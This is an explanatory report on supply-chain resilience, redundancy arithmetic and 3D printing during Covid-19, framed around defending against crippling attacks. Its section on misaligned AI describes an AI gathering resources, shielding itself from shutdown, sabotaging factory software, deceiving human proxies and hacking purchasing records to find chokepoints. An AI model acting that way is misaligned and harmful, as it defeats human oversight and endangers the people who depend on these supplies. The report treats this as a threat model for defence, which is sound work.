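# Local and distributed manufacturing: protection against crippling attacks, and what a misaligned AI could make with it

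## What local manufacturing is, and why it matters for AI risk

Local manufacturing means making goods close to the people who use them, instead of in a few big factories that supply a continent or the whole world. It includes both a government bringing an antibiotics plant back from abroad and a village workshop printing spare parts for tractors. Public interest in where goods come from grew during the COVID-19 pandemic, when households faced shortages. Local manufacturing also matters to some people who worry about advanced AI. A society with many places to make things might withstand an attack that shut its largest factories or cut its trade. But an AI that wanted to cause harm would also need people or machines to make things for it, and more workshops would give it more places to get them made.

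### How products came to depend on distant suppliers

Few factories today turn raw materials into a finished product. A carmaker, for example, designs and assembles the car but buys most of the parts. Its direct suppliers are its first tier, their suppliers are the second, and the chain continues back to mines, wells and farms. *Building Resilient Supply Chains*, in the 2022 Economic Report of the President, estimates that a large firm has hundreds of direct suppliers and thousands in the second tier.

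One example is a hot tub made by Bullfrog Spas, a company in Utah that employs 500 people to assemble it from almost 1,850 parts. The parts come from seven countries and 14 American states, so only the final assembly is local. The top shell starts as a sheet of acrylic from Kentucky, then gets a different plastic in Nevada and a coat of a chemical from Georgia. Many of the motors travel from China to Mexico, where workers build them into pumps that go by road to Utah. Together the parts travel nearly 900,000 miles.

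A factory like this can have working machines and a full staff and still lose output. Nordqvist (2026), in *Why a port disruption can reach factories far inland*, describes a simulation of trouble at the Port of Los Angeles in which manufacturing states far from the sea lose production. Freight can take other routes, but only until those routes fill up. (The losses come from a model of the freight network and not from an actual closure.)

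Ford once tried the opposite arrangement. In the 1930s its River Rouge plant had its own steel mill, glass factory, rubber factory, power plant and paper mill. Ford also owned coal mines in Kentucky and West Virginia and a rubber plantation in Brazil, so outside suppliers could hold up little of its production. But when car sales collapsed in the Great Depression, Ford still had to pay the fixed costs of making every component, while Chrysler, which bought more of its parts, left those costs with its suppliers. River Rouge also put a great deal of production on a single site, so it was self-sufficient but not distributed.

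Production is concentrated mainly because of economies of scale, meaning that the cost of each unit falls as output grows. If a plant costs *F* to build, and each unit then costs *c* in materials and labour, the average cost of a unit is *F*/*q* + *c*, where *q* is the number of units the plant makes over its life. A new computer-chip factory costs at least $12 billion, which is $1,200 a chip if it makes ten million chips and $12 a chip if it makes a billion. Such a factory is profitable only if it runs close to full capacity, so there is room for only a few.

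Specialisation has the same effect. A supplier that makes one component for many customers can spend more on improving it than any single customer would. Shipping containers and cheap communications then let firms put each step of production wherever it cost least. The share of world trade that crossed at least two borders rose from 37 percent in 1970 to nearly 50 percent in 2014.

Meanwhile, firms cut their spare stock and the extra staff who would have had time to solve problems. The Economic Report of the President partly blames how companies reward their managers. Company accounts show the savings from a cheaper supplier immediately, but not the value of being able to withstand a shortage until one happens.

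This creates chokepoints, which are inputs, sites or routes so concentrated that losing one stops everything that depends on it. *Chokepoints in global supply chains* (Gambacorta, 2026) traces them to concentration combined with a lack of substitutes. A region's only brick factory is not a chokepoint if builders can switch to concrete blocks. Solar panels come closer to having one, since in 2022 China had 97 percent of the world market for the silicon ingots and wafers that go into them.

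Some industries are chokepoints for nearly everyone. Economists who mapped 417 American industries found that each had direct links to only 11 others on average. But a few hubs, including electricity, steel mills and oil refineries, supplied so many others that almost any two industries were only a few links apart. An attacker who knew which industries were hubs could do widespread damage without attacking most factories.

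Most trade flows are still fairly diversified, according to the OECD (2025), a group of mostly rich democracies. But the OECD also reports that excessive concentration of imports rose by 50 percent worldwide between the late 1990s and the early 2020s, with nearly all of the increase outside its member countries.

### Additive, reshored and distributed production

Discussions of local production run together three ideas that come apart in practice.

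Additive manufacturing, or 3D printing, builds an object layer by layer from a digital file, without a mould or a tool specific to that part. The technique can be used locally or centrally, since the printer can stand in a village workshop or in a hall with five hundred others that serves half the world.

In reshoring, a company brings production back from abroad to the country where people use the goods, often with a government's encouragement. The production may return to one site or to many.

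In distributed manufacturing, many smaller sites, usually near their users, make goods that a few large sites would otherwise make. These sites do not need to use 3D printers. Bakeries and the machine shops of industrial towns are examples.

The differences between local, distributed and independent production matter most when something breaks. Suppose a country replaces its only supplier of a drug, a foreign factory, with one factory at home. Production is now local but no more distributed than before, and a single fire could still stop it. Now suppose a thousand workshops print a part and all buy their metal powder from one company. Production is distributed, but the workshops are not independent, because losing the powder would stop them all. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, the loss of several supposedly separate sites through one thing they share. Pharmaceutical Online's *Why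 Supplier Diversification Doesn't Ensure Supply Safety* applies the point to medicines, arguing that buyers learn little from counting suppliers unless those suppliers stay independent when a critical material, skill or route fails.

Raw materials are usually the weak spot in local manufacturing. At a workshop whose proceedings appear in the National Academies' *System and Supply Chain* (2022), Lonnie Love, a researcher at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, described a company that was moving production of water bottles home from China. The bottles were 99 percent air, so shipping the plastic instead fit far more material into the same space. But the company still depended on plastic arriving by ship.

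Love's larger point was about *F*, the fixed cost in the cost formula. A conventional car assembly plant costs billions of dollars to build, while a microfactory that prints vehicles costs millions. Small plants can begin to compete with large ones when a new technique cuts the fixed cost that much. Without such a technique, as in advanced chips, spreading production out makes each unit much more expensive.

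Nor does "local" amount to "safer". Bringing all production inside national borders would weaken resilience as well as growth, the OECD concluded.

### What a misaligned AI could attack, and what it would need

A misaligned AI is one that pursues goals its makers and users did not intend. The usual argument for expecting trouble from a very capable one is that almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and less risk of interference. The AI would therefore have a reason to gather resources and to protect itself from people, who might switch it off. Researchers call this instrumental convergence. The argument has held up under more than a decade of criticism, but its steps are still speculative.

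Production is an obvious target for a misaligned AI. Factories, ports and power grids run on software, so an intruder could halt machines, corrupt the files that describe a part, or scramble orders until firms lose track of their stock. A person or a drone could also wreck a transformer or a chemical plant that takes a year to replace. The damage would spread through hubs and chokepoints to firms that the attacker never touched. An attack becomes crippling when the lost supply takes longer to return than people can last on stocks and substitutes. At that point a society may also lose the means to fight back.

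To make or move physical things, a misaligned AI would need robots that it controls or human proxies, meaning people who act for it knowingly, for pay, or because they have been deceived about the purpose. It might send a design to a contract manufacturer, a firm that makes parts to its customers' drawings and may never meet them. It would also depend on the economy it was attacking for its chips, electricity and cooling equipment. An AI that planned ahead would therefore have a reason to secure its own production before it damaged anyone else's, so this report considers who can get things made, and where, as well as how factories survive attacks.

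### Buterin's claim that resilience is safe to build

The best-known case for local production as a defence comes from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), he argued that people should choose which technologies to speed up and favour those that make defending easier than attacking. He named this approach d/acc, with the "d" standing for defence, decentralisation, democracy or "differential". He thinks free and open societies last longer where attack is difficult, as in Switzerland, which was protected by its mountains.

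Buterin considers resilient infrastructure the most underrated large-scale physical defence, ahead of missile shields. He thinks tools that reduce or remove people's dependence on long international supply chains are a valuable defence with "a low risk of turning out to be useful for offense". Nearly all his reasons concern how these tools protect people, rather than why they would be hard to misuse.

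One reason is nuclear war, where he expects supply disruption to kill more people than blast and radiation. Model estimates support him on the scale of the indirect deaths. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026) collects estimates that include 21 million direct deaths if India and Pakistan exchanged 100 Hiroshima-sized bombs. Estimates of how many people would lack enough food two years after a nuclear war range from 0.26 to 5.3 billion, depending on the war's size and how the food system responds. The 2025 review *Extinction of the human species* notes that another modelling team expects much less soot to reach the upper atmosphere, and so a milder famine.

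The cause of that famine fits Buterin's argument less well. In these models, people starve because soot blocks the sunlight and harvests fail, and the loss of trade makes it worse. In models where trade continues and the food system adapts on a large scale, many of the famine deaths, perhaps all, are preventable, so long supply chains that keep working would help in this disaster. A village that grew its own grain would be in serious trouble under a dark sky, and its solar panels would produce less power.

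His other piece of evidence is Starlink, the satellite internet service, which kept Ukraine connected after the Russian invasion with very little equipment on the ground. This is the stronger of the two because the system was tested in a real attack. Blockchain Commons, a group that designs open digital infrastructure, objects that a single corporation owns Starlink. That company's decisions can affect all of the dishes, even though they are scattered across a country.

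In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Buterin asked what the Starlink of electricity or of food would look like, and suggested independent solar power for every home and village and a stronger capacity to grow food independently. He added vaccines more tentatively. The essay had already described a future in which people around the world could get open-source vaccines, made locally and taken as a nose spray, within a month of an outbreak. The wafers in solar panels come almost entirely from one country, but an installed panel works for decades without another delivery. A country that still has to build most of its panels would therefore be vulnerable if the supply of wafers stopped, even though households that already have panels would be well protected.

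The essay hardly argues for its claim that the risk of misuse is low, and relies largely on examples such as solar panels and potato fields, which are difficult to hurt anyone with. A machine shop is easier to misuse. Lathes, printers and electronics benches are dual-use, meaning that they can serve ordinary or protective purposes and also harmful ones, and whoever directs general production capacity decides what it makes. At the workshop where Love spoke of opening manufacturing to more people, a co-chair, Ajay Malshe of Purdue University, wanted to make things where soldiers in combat need them.

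Buterin himself makes some points that support this objection. He accepts that sorting technologies into offensive and defensive will be imperfect, and that a technology's role may change over time. He also warns that anyone can already send a genetic sequence to a laboratory and receive the synthesised material within five days, an example of made-to-order production that serves whoever places the order. In the interview, he was wary of military technology because work an engineer does to help Ukraine may be used somewhere quite different a year later. The same concern applies to a workshop that can make almost any metal part.

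Much therefore depends on how general the equipment has to be. Solar panels, water filters and seed stores do one job each and would be of little use to an attacker, but they cannot replace a broken pump or a missing circuit board. Equipment that can replace those things can also make many other things. Buterin later addressed part of this problem in *d/acc* (2025), where he suggested holding owners liable when an AI takes over their equipment, for instance by hacking it, and uses it to do catastrophic harm.

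## How spreading production changes the damage an attack can do

Extra workshops protect a society only if those that survive an attack can take over the work of those that do not. An invented example with round numbers shows how much the protection depends on this.

### A product with ten parts

Suppose a water pump needs all ten of its parts, and each part comes from a single site. On any given day, each site has a 10 percent chance, independent of the others, of being out of action because of a fire, a strike or a broken machine. All ten parts are then available together only 0.9¹⁰ of the time, or about 35 percent.

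If every part has three sites, each big enough to meet the whole demand alone, a part runs out only when all three fail on the same day, which happens one day in a thousand (0.1³). The assembler can then build pumps on about 99 percent of days (0.999¹⁰). Two sites per part would bring the figure to 90 percent, so most of the improvement comes from the first backup.

If each site has a chance *p* of being out, and each of the *m* parts is made at *k* full-size sites, production can run with probability (1 − *p*ᵏ)ᵐ.

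The formula holds only if the sites fail independently. Suppose all thirty sites mould their parts from the same resin, which comes from one chemical plant that is also out 10 percent of the time. The chance of building pumps drops to 0.9 × 0.99, or about 89 percent. This is a common-cause failure, and even a hundred sites per part could not raise the chance above 90 percent. A second resin plant would raise it to 98 percent. A shared port, power grid or printer software can cause the same kind of failure.

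Something close to this happened with the essential antibiotic piperacillin-tazobactam. *A pharmaceutical policy accident*, a study of the shortage, describes simultaneous bottlenecks at Pfizer in Italy, Hospira in India and Hisun in China, all within one supply chain that Pfizer led and that had no backup. Regulators in several countries appear to have assumed that other sources could replace what Pfizer no longer delivered, and seem to have missed how concentrated the global supply had become.

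*Pharmaceutical Supply Chain Reliability and Effects on Drug Shortages* (Tucker and Daskin, 2021) applies the pump calculation to real records for generic injectable cancer drugs. It models the supplier of the active ingredient, the plant, and the production line inside the plant. With one of each, the drug is short about 10 percent of the time, which matches what shortage staff at a large health system saw. Adding a second plant reduces that to 7 percent, adding a second ingredient supplier reduces it to 4 percent, and adding both reduces it to about 1 percent.

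The ingredient supplier matters most because it is the layer most often out of action. A typical supplier runs for 17 years before it fails and then takes 1.2 years to recover. Adding a third supplier barely helps, since by then the single plant is the weak point. Tucker and Daskin assume that failures are independent, which makes 1 percent a best case. They name natural disasters and pandemics as exceptions, and a coordinated attack would be another.

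### Duplicating a factory and splitting one

Spreading production out does not always add spare capacity. A firm may divide one factory's work among three sites that each make a third of the output. If each site is out 10 percent of the time, independently of the others, average output is 90 percent of the full amount, the same as with one factory that is out equally often. The chance of a total stop falls from one in ten to one in a thousand, but the chance of full output also falls, from 90 percent to 73 percent, because any of the three sites can fail. This is a good trade for drinking water or insulin, where some is far better than none.

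Splitting production helps more when a product has many parts. The pump factory can build only as many pumps as its scarcest part allows. If three third-size sites make each part, average pump output rises from 35 percent to about 60 percent, because losing one site now cuts output by a third instead of stopping it. The factory then reaches full output only 4 percent of the time.

A middle option is to make each part at three sites that can each meet half the demand, so any two can meet all of it. The table compares the arrangements for the hypothetical pump.

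| Sites for each part | Capacity built, compared with need | Chance of full output | Fewest hits that stop all output |
|---|---|---|---|
| One full-size | 1 times | 35% | 1 |
| Three third-size | 1 times | 4% | 3 |
| Three half-size | 1.5 times | 75% | 3 |
| Two full-size | 2 times | 90% | 2 |
| Three full-size | 3 times | 99% | 3 |
| Three full-size, all using one resin plant | 3 times | 89% | 1 |

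### An attacker who chooses targets

The last column matters more than the one beside it when an intelligent opponent causes the disruption. Fires and strikes can happen at any site, but an attacker picks the site whose loss does the most damage.

With one site per part, a hit on any site stops pump production. With three full-size sites per part, an attacker has to hit all three sites that make the same part, and production then stops even though the other 27 sites are undamaged. Three random hits among the thirty sites would have only about a one in 400 chance of doing this. The protection therefore depends partly on the attacker not knowing which sites make the same part, which an AI could learn by breaking into the assembler's purchasing records.

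If all thirty sites depend on one resin plant, one hit is again enough to cripple production. The owner has paid for three times the necessary capacity and is no safer from this attacker than before. An attacker will look for the layer with the fewest duplicates, which may be far upstream, as with rare earth refining. Duplicating any other layer does not raise the number of hits needed.

Some real networks have layers this thin. In 2022, gunmen attacked two electrical substations in North Carolina and cut off about 45,000 customers for days (Stein, 2026, *How drone warfare is rewriting the economics of infrastructure*). Stein, an investor, argues that dispersing capacity makes each site a less attractive target, which is reasonable as long as the sites do not share a substation. Damage can also spread from plant to plant. In 1998, two labor strikes at General Motors parts plants stopped work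 at a hundred more parts plants and then at 26 assembly plants (Elliott, Golub and Leduc, 2020, *Supply Network Formation and Fragility*).

The damage from losing a firm depends heavily on the firm's size and its position in the supply network. *Agent-Based Disruption Simulation on an Edge-Level Product-Annotated Supply Network* (Rolf, Inoue and Lang, 2026) cites an analysis of Hungarian tax records that found 32 firms, 0.035 percent of the total, whose individual failures would each cut the country's production by about 23 percent. In the paper's own simulation of some 77,000 firms in the car industry, the failure of a well-connected supplier took down 16 or 17 other firms on average, while the failure of a supplier with a single business link took down about one at most.

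To find the suppliers whose loss would do the most damage, attackers and defenders need to know how hard each supplier's products are to replace, as well as who supplies whom. Of the 50 suppliers whose loss did the most damage in the simulation, Rolf and colleagues could identify 20 from the shape of the network alone, and 32 when they also considered how hard the products were to replace.

Planners usually look for weak points with a stress test, in which they assume a particular shock and calculate its effects, so the results depend on which shocks they think of. *Reverse Stress Testing for Supply Chain Resilience* (2025) describes starting from a failure and working back to the events that could cause it, which is closer to how an attacker would plan.

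### Stocks and the speed of recovery

None of these figures measures how long a stoppage lasts, and a day without pumps is very different from a year without them. Planners use "time to recover" for the time until lost supply returns, and "time to survive" for how long users can last on stocks and substitutes. When the time to recover is longer, users go short for roughly the difference.

If the pump assembler keeps 30 days' stock of each part and a destroyed site takes 120 days to rebuild, the assembler stands idle for 90 days. Doubling the stock would cut this to 60 days. An idle production line elsewhere that could start within 30 days would prevent the stoppage, even if nobody ever rebuilt the lost site. SCDigest, a trade publication, likewise argues that recovery should be measured by regained volume, which might come from a second shift at another plant.

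The two measures grew out of work with Ford. *Managing Risks and Disruptions in Automotive Supply Chain*, by Simchi-Levi and colleagues, describes a model that removes one supplier at a time, allocates the remaining stock as well as possible and calculates the financial loss. A company using it can wait to estimate how likely a disaster is until it knows how large the loss would be. This suits attacks by an AI, because nobody has a record of how often they happen. According to MIT News, the highest risk at Ford came from 2 percent of suppliers. Some of the parts with the greatest financial impact were cheap, so a buyer ranking suppliers by spending would overlook them.

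Cheap parts are also cheap to store, so a bigger stock is the obvious remedy for goods that keep. Switzerland prescribes diamorphine, or medical heroin, to some people with opioid addiction, and gets it from a single source. *Switzerland's Dependence on a Diamorphine Monopoly* recommends adding the drug to the country's compulsory stocks, which could cover gaps of up to three months. But the ingredient suppliers in Tucker and Daskin's data took more than a year on average to recover. A three-month stock gives time to find another source, but if there is none, it only delays the shortage.

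In Tucker and Daskin's results, adding a second production line inside the plant cuts shortages from one every 4.7 years to one every 10.5, but the average shortage lasts a year instead of six months. Lines break often and take about a month to fix. A spare line covers those breakdowns, so the remaining shortages come from failures that are slow to repair. Faster repair helps in every case. If each layer recovered twice as fast, the drug with no backups would be short 5 percent of the time instead of 10 percent, about the same improvement as adding a second supplier.

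How quickly idle capacity comes into use depends on what is ready. Ovalle, Pulsipher and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Reactive Operation of General Topology Supply Chain and Manufacturing Networks*, write that in the first days after a disruption a chemical company can raise output at undamaged plants, reroute stock, buy from competitors, and delay or cancel some orders so that scarce material goes to the customers who need it most. They add that managers tend to make these choices plant by plant, which gives worse results than a joint plan would.

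Undamaged plants may have little spare capacity. European factories use about 78 percent of their capacity, so on average they could raise output by roughly a quarter. Many small suppliers have no spare capacity, so even ten of them could not replace the output of one that is lost.

Factories can also switch to a different product. During the COVID-19 pandemic, French companies that had never sold masks, gowns or hand gel began making them. Pachot, Albouy-Kissi and colleagues (2022), in *Decision support system for distributed manufacturing based on input-output analysis*, explain such switches by shared know-how, which they estimate from trade data. If countries that export one product also tend to export another, the two probably need similar skills. They used this to suggest nearby substitute suppliers to French firms. Their method identifies plausible switches but doesn't estimate how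 long they take. Switching production of medicines is slow because a regulator has to review the change.

### Substitutes and detours

A shortage also shrinks when buyers accept substitutes for what they ordered. Amico, Verginer and colleagues (2024), in *Adapting to disruptions*, measured how much this helps using records of opioid painkillers in the United States, where the Drug Enforcement Administration tracks every shipment. From 500 million shipments between 2006 and 2014, they reconstructed 40 billion routes from manufacturers through more than a thousand distributors to 200,000 pharmacies, hospitals and practitioners.

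Amico and colleagues define reroute flexibility as a distributor's willingness to accept another maker's pills with the same active ingredient, measured from 0 to 1. Suppose a distributor wants four boxes of its usual brand, and its wholesaler has two of those and two of another maker's. With a flexibility of 0 the distributor gets two boxes, and with 0.5 it gets three. Rerouting uses only existing business links, so nobody has to find and vet a new supplier during a crisis.

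They then simulated a halt in production of the painkiller oxycodone, with stocks at the top of the supply chain cut by 70 percent. After 40 days, the final buyers lacked 6 percent of what they needed, or more than three million doses. With full flexibility they lacked 5 percent, a difference of about 500,000 doses. Flexibility did more to delay the shortage. It lengthened the time before the shortfall reached a critical level by up to 80 percent, although it helped little if that level was very low or very high.

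Flexible routing sent pills on detours through more distributors and slowed distribution on average, in some periods by more than a factor of two. Beyond a certain point, extra flexibility made the shortage worse, and the longer production stayed down, the less flexibility it took to reach that point. Amico and colleagues conclude that regulators would have to watch the routes continuously to know how much flexibility to encourage.

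Rerouting only redistributes the remaining pills. It also requires that some distributors already had two or more sources before the attack. The simulation slightly overstates the benefit because it treats all pills with the same active ingredient as interchangeable, whatever their dose or packaging.

Engineered parts are harder to replace. Robert Bosch Korea lists 101 products, from brakes to door modules, but the records of its sales to the carmaker Beijing Hyundai show only engine control units and diagnostic systems. A firm that makes only door modules overlaps with Bosch's catalogue but couldn't replace the parts Bosch sells to Beijing Hyundai. Rolf and colleagues found about 31,000 possible replacement suppliers for the typical lost part when they counted any firm with an overlapping catalogue, but only about 830 when they required a similar product. Under the stricter requirement,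 some parts had none.

Under the stricter rule, losing a hub set off a chain of failures four to five times larger. That multiple is uncertain, and it ranged from 1.2 to 18 under other assumptions. The researchers had product data for only 6 percent of the links and had to estimate the rest. They also judged similarity from product names, which don't show whether a part fits or has passed the customer's tests. Even so, counting the factories in the right industry clearly overstates how many could step in.

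### Why a supply network can collapse suddenly

In the pump example, reliability declines smoothly as sites get worse. Elliott and colleagues used an economic model to show that long supply chains can behave differently. In the model, each firm needs *m* custom inputs and has *n* possible suppliers for each. A link between a firm and a supplier works with probability *x*, because deliveries can be late, specifications can be misread and contracts can fall through.

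Let *r* be the chance that a supplier can produce. Each supplier then delivers with probability *xr*, all *n* suppliers of an input fail with probability (1 − *xr*)ⁿ, and the firm gets everything it needs with probability (1 − (1 − *xr*)ⁿ)ᵐ. This is the pump formula, except that each supplier also has suppliers, so its reliability comes from the same calculation one tier further back. Starting with standard goods that anyone can buy (*r* = 1) and applying the formula at every tier gives the reliability of a long chain.

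If each product in a supply chain needs two inputs, with two suppliers for each, and links work 90 percent of the time, reliability settles at about 97 percent, however long the chain. If links work 85 percent of the time, it settles at 86 percent, but at 84 percent it falls to zero in a long enough chain. The threshold is 27/32, a little over 84 percent, where reliability drops from 79 percent to zero. Above the threshold, backup suppliers make up for the losses at each tier, while below it each tier is slightly less reliable than the one before, and the losses compound.

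Production collapses completely only in very long supply chains. If links work 80 percent of the time, a firm four tiers from standard goods can still produce 78 percent of the time, compared with 42 percent at ten tiers and about 1 percent at fourteen. Shortening the chain of custom inputs therefore protects production, even if the remaining suppliers are geographically distant.

The cliff in reliability disappears if each firm needs only one custom input, in which case reliability declines gradually, or if firms can buy from any working supplier without an established relationship. Common standards for parts bring an industry closer to the second case, and they may do as much for resilience as extra factories.

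Elliott and colleagues give tighter credit, a backlog in the commercial courts and an epidemic as examples of small shocks that weaken every link slightly. An intruder who corrupted a small share of the orders and payments across an industry would have a similar effect without destroying any machines. The damage could spread to other industries, because in the model a product at the threshold puts every product that depends on it, directly or indirectly, at risk of the same collapse. The model is theoretical and does not establish how close any real industry is to its threshold, but it suggests that a network can look healthy until it fails.

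### What spare capacity costs, and who would pay

Spare capacity is expensive when factories are expensive. If three full-size plants split the output of one, the fixed cost per unit triples. For example, making a billion chips in three $12 billion factories instead of one raises the fixed cost from $12 to $36 a chip. Three half-size plants would cost less than three full-size ones, but usually more than half as much, because small plants lose economies of scale.

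A second supplier can add little to the cost of a simple medicine. Tucker and Daskin studied vincristine, a drug for childhood cancers that sold for $5.55 a millilitre. They calculated that a company with one supplier, one plant and one production line breaks even at $4.36. Adding a second supplier raises the break-even price to $4.64 and cuts shortages from 10 percent of the time to 4 percent, so the company could add one without raising its price. Adding a second plant as well raises the break-even price to $5.71, which is more than the drug sold for.

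Adding a second supplier would still reduce the company's profit. By Tucker and Daskin's figures, it costs about $34,000 a year and would bring in about $16,000 from extra sales during averted shortages. The company earns more without a second supplier until the price reaches $9.06. This calculation leaves out the harm to children who miss treatment. Some of the cost data are assumptions, but even if they were considerably wrong, there would still be a gap between what the company can afford and what it profits from.

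A general price increase would be a wasteful way to close the gap. Raising the price from $5.55 to $9.06 would cost buyers about $300,000 a year, while a payment of about $18,000 tied to the second supplier would be enough to make that supplier worthwhile. The buyer would have to check that the second supplier existed and did not get its materials from the same place as the first. Few buyers of medicines now look at the structure of the supply chain, and companies disclose little about it.

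Elliott and colleagues found the same gap in their theoretical network. A firm whose suppliers are already reliable has little reason to spend more on its own links, and rivals entering the market reduce the profit that would pay for them. Under a range of conditions, firms acting separately end up at the threshold where a small shock brings down the whole network, a position in which a planner who counted everyone's losses would never leave them.

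Governments are the most likely to pay for protection against a deliberate attack, because it benefits everyone who depends on the product, including people who never buy it, and because companies can't use past failure rates to estimate the risk of an attack that has not happened yet. A government could afford second suppliers for many drugs like vincristine, but two spare chip factories would cost it $24 billion before they made any chips.

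## What 3D printing can replace when supply fails

A spare factory is expensive partly because it can usually replace only one other factory. The mould that shapes a pump housing cannot shape a ventilator valve, so a government that wanted cover for both would have to buy two sets of equipment and leave them idle. A 3D printer can switch from one to the other within a day, so one idle machine can back up thousands of different parts. But printers are slow, so how much they help depends on how many copies people need and how soon, and on whether the printers still have material, power and files that nobody has tampered with.

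### Why a printer can switch products

Most plastic goods come from injection moulding, in which a machine forces melted plastic into a hollow metal mould, lets it cool and pushes out the part. The cycle is fast, but a toolmaker first has to cut a mould for each shape. Casting, forging and stamping also depend on tooling, meaning moulds, dies and fixtures made for a single part.

Additive manufacturing avoids this step, because software only has to divide the design into thin slices for the printer to build. In plastic extrusion, the process most home printers use, a hot nozzle melts a plastic thread (the filament) and draws each slice with it. In resin curing, light hardens a liquid resin layer by layer, which gives finer detail. In metal powder fusion, a laser or electron beam melts the shape of each slice in a bed of metal powder, and the machine then spreads fresh powder for the next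 one.

To change products, the operator loads a different file. If the new part uses the same material, printing can start almost at once.

### When printing costs less than moulding

Printing saves the price of the mould, but each part costs more. Suppose a mould costs *T*, each moulded part then costs *b*, and each printed part costs *a*. Making *N* parts costs *T* + *bN* with the mould and *aN* with the printer. The two totals are equal when

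*N* = *T* / (*a* − *b*)

If the mould costs $20,000, each moulded part costs $1 and each printed part costs $11, printing costs $10 more per part, so the break-even volume is 20,000 / 10, or 2,000 parts. For 500 parts, printing costs $5,500 and moulding costs $20,500. For 10,000 parts, printing costs $110,000 and moulding costs $30,000.

Printing can be cheaper than moulding when many different parts are needed. A repair depot that needs 200 copies each of 100 different parts would spend about $2 million on moulds and moulding, but $220,000 on printing.

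If somebody already owns the mould, as is normal for mass-produced goods in peacetime, *T* has been spent and printing almost never pays. If an attack destroys the mould or cuts off the factory that holds it, the comparison must again include *T*, as well as the weeks it may take to cut a new mould.

Sztorch, Brząkalski and colleagues calculated these costs for a 65-gram plastic face shield in *Processing Technologies for Crisis Response on the Example of COVID-19 Pandemic* (2021).

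| | One printer | 200 printers | Mould making one at a time | Mould making four at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good shields per day | 5 | 1,030 | 2,120 | 8,480 |
| Design and mould | $250 | $250 | $12,450 | $16,000 |
| Machines | $1,000 | $200,000 | $75,000 | $90,000 |
| Cost per shield | $2.14 | $2.16 | $0.40 | $0.26 |
| Electricity per shield (kWh) | 0.39 | 0.52 | 0.09 | 0.03 |

With the simpler mould, printing and moulding cost the same at about 7,000 shields. The mould makes that many in a little over three days, while a single printer would need almost four years. The costs per shield include material, electricity and a share of the machine's price, but not labour, such as taking each finished print off the machine. Printing a shield also takes at least four times as much electricity as moulding one, which would matter if an attack had damaged the power grid.

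### How many printers a shortage would take

In a shortage, speed matters more than cost. A country that needs a million parts a day would need 50,000 printers if each made 20 a day. At five a day, the rate the table gives for shields, it would need 200,000 printers, costing about $200 million. Around 118 moulding machines with four-part moulds could make as many for about $12 million.

Lighter designs print faster. *3-D Printed Protective Equipment during COVID-19 Pandemic* timed four freely available shield frames and found that one frame took between 1 hour 40 minutes and 3 hours 17 minutes. A printer running around the clock could make 7 to 14 frames a day if someone was always there to remove them. Prusa Research, a Czech printer maker, got about eight shields a day from each machine, according to TechRadar's *DIY 3D printed face shields could help against Covid-19*. Its more than 500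 printers could together make about 4,000 a day.

Output is much higher for small parts because a printer can make many at once. A single print run can produce 300 nasal swabs in about 3 hours 40 minutes, according to *Industrial applications of 3D printing to scale-up production of COVID-19-related medical equipment*. At six runs a day, one printer would make 1,800 swabs, which would then need cleaning and sterilising.

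Printing metal parts is slow. *Resilience Analysis of Additive Manufacturing-enabled Supply Chains*, a University of Guelph study, assumes that powder fusion deposits 200 cubic millimetres a minute. At that rate, a solid cube five centimetres across takes more than ten hours, although newer machines with several lasers are faster.

### What people printed during Covid-19

Early in the pandemic, a hospital in Brescia, Italy, needed ventilator valves that the manufacturer could not supply in time. *Frugal innovation in a crisis* describes how Isinnova, a local start-up, copied the valve, tested a prototype at the hospital and enlisted other printer owners nearby. Each valve took about 30 minutes to print, and the group made 100 within 24 hours.

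The job suited printing well because the part was small, the hospital needed only a hundred, and its staff could check at once whether the copy worked. Most makers took on the harder job of printing protective equipment, which hospitals use up by the million. *A critical review of initial 3D printed products* (Novak, Loy and colleagues, 2020) covers 91 printing projects that began before 1 April 2020, and protective equipment made up 60 percent of the products.

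The fullest American count comes from America Makes' *Assessing the Role of Additive Manufacturing* (2021). America Makes is a public-private institute for 3D printing, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, paid for the study. It estimates that between 15 February and 15 July 2020 people in the United States printed:

- 38 million face shield parts
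- 12 million nasal swabs
- 2.5 million ear savers, the straps that take the pull of a mask off the ears
- 242,000 mask parts
- 116,000 ventilator parts

The estimates are rough because they rest on a survey of 327 producers, a few interviews and press reports. Carmakers, universities, schools and hobbyists contributed more than 33,000 printers, and one equipment supplier assembled 5,000 volunteers with 14,000 printers. Few of these people had made medical equipment before.

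Whether hospitals used an item depended mostly on what would happen if it failed. They readily accepted face shields, which are simple, easy to disinfect and worn over a mask as a second layer of protection. They also accepted ear savers because these are not medical devices.

Printed nasal swabs carried more risk, since a bad swab can miss an infection, but hospitals could test them against commercial ones. At one hospital that printed its own, results from the two kinds agreed 96.8 percent of the time (*Clinical Evaluation of In-House-Produced 3D-Printed Nasopharyngeal Swabs for COVID-19 Testing*). The University of South Florida's printed swabs cost between 26 and 46 cents each, compared with about a dollar for commercial ones. Printing helped most with swabs because ordinary production was concentrated in Italy and new machines for making ordinary swabs could take months to arrive.

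Printing helped least with N95 respirators, the close-fitting masks that filter at least 95 percent of fine particles. Makers printed frames to hold a smaller piece of filter, but the frames had trouble passing the fit test, and the filter material was itself scarce. Hospitals preferred to sterilise and reuse the respirators they had. *3D-printed N95 equivalent for personal protective equipment shortages* (Dalla, Bacon and colleagues, 2021) describes a printed mask that a hospital in Kansas City approved, but by then the hospital had enough ordinary equipment. Gloves and gowns were also in severe shortage, but printers could not make them effectively.

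### How the crisis programme checked designs

At first anyone could post a design, and many came without test results. In late March 2020 the FDA, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) and America Makes began working together to sort the designs. Makers uploaded files to an NIH website, VA staff tested the promising ones, and those that passed got a badge for clinical use. America Makes also matched producers with hospitals.

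By 3 August, according to the FDA, the website had published 685 designs, and 33 of them, about 5 percent, had the badge. The badge applied only when a maker used the printer and material the reviewers had specified, and it was not FDA approval. It also covered only the design. The director of a Wisconsin care home sent mask designs that had the badge to a local high school with printers, then decided not to use the masks because nobody could confirm how well the school had made them.

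The matching service had matched 943,678 items with users by the same date, a small fraction of the 53 million that America Makes estimated. Most supplies moved informally, and 53 percent of producers found recipients mainly by word of mouth. The figures also conflict. The FDA counted 348,361 matched masks, more than the number of mask parts that America Makes thought the whole country had printed a few weeks earlier.

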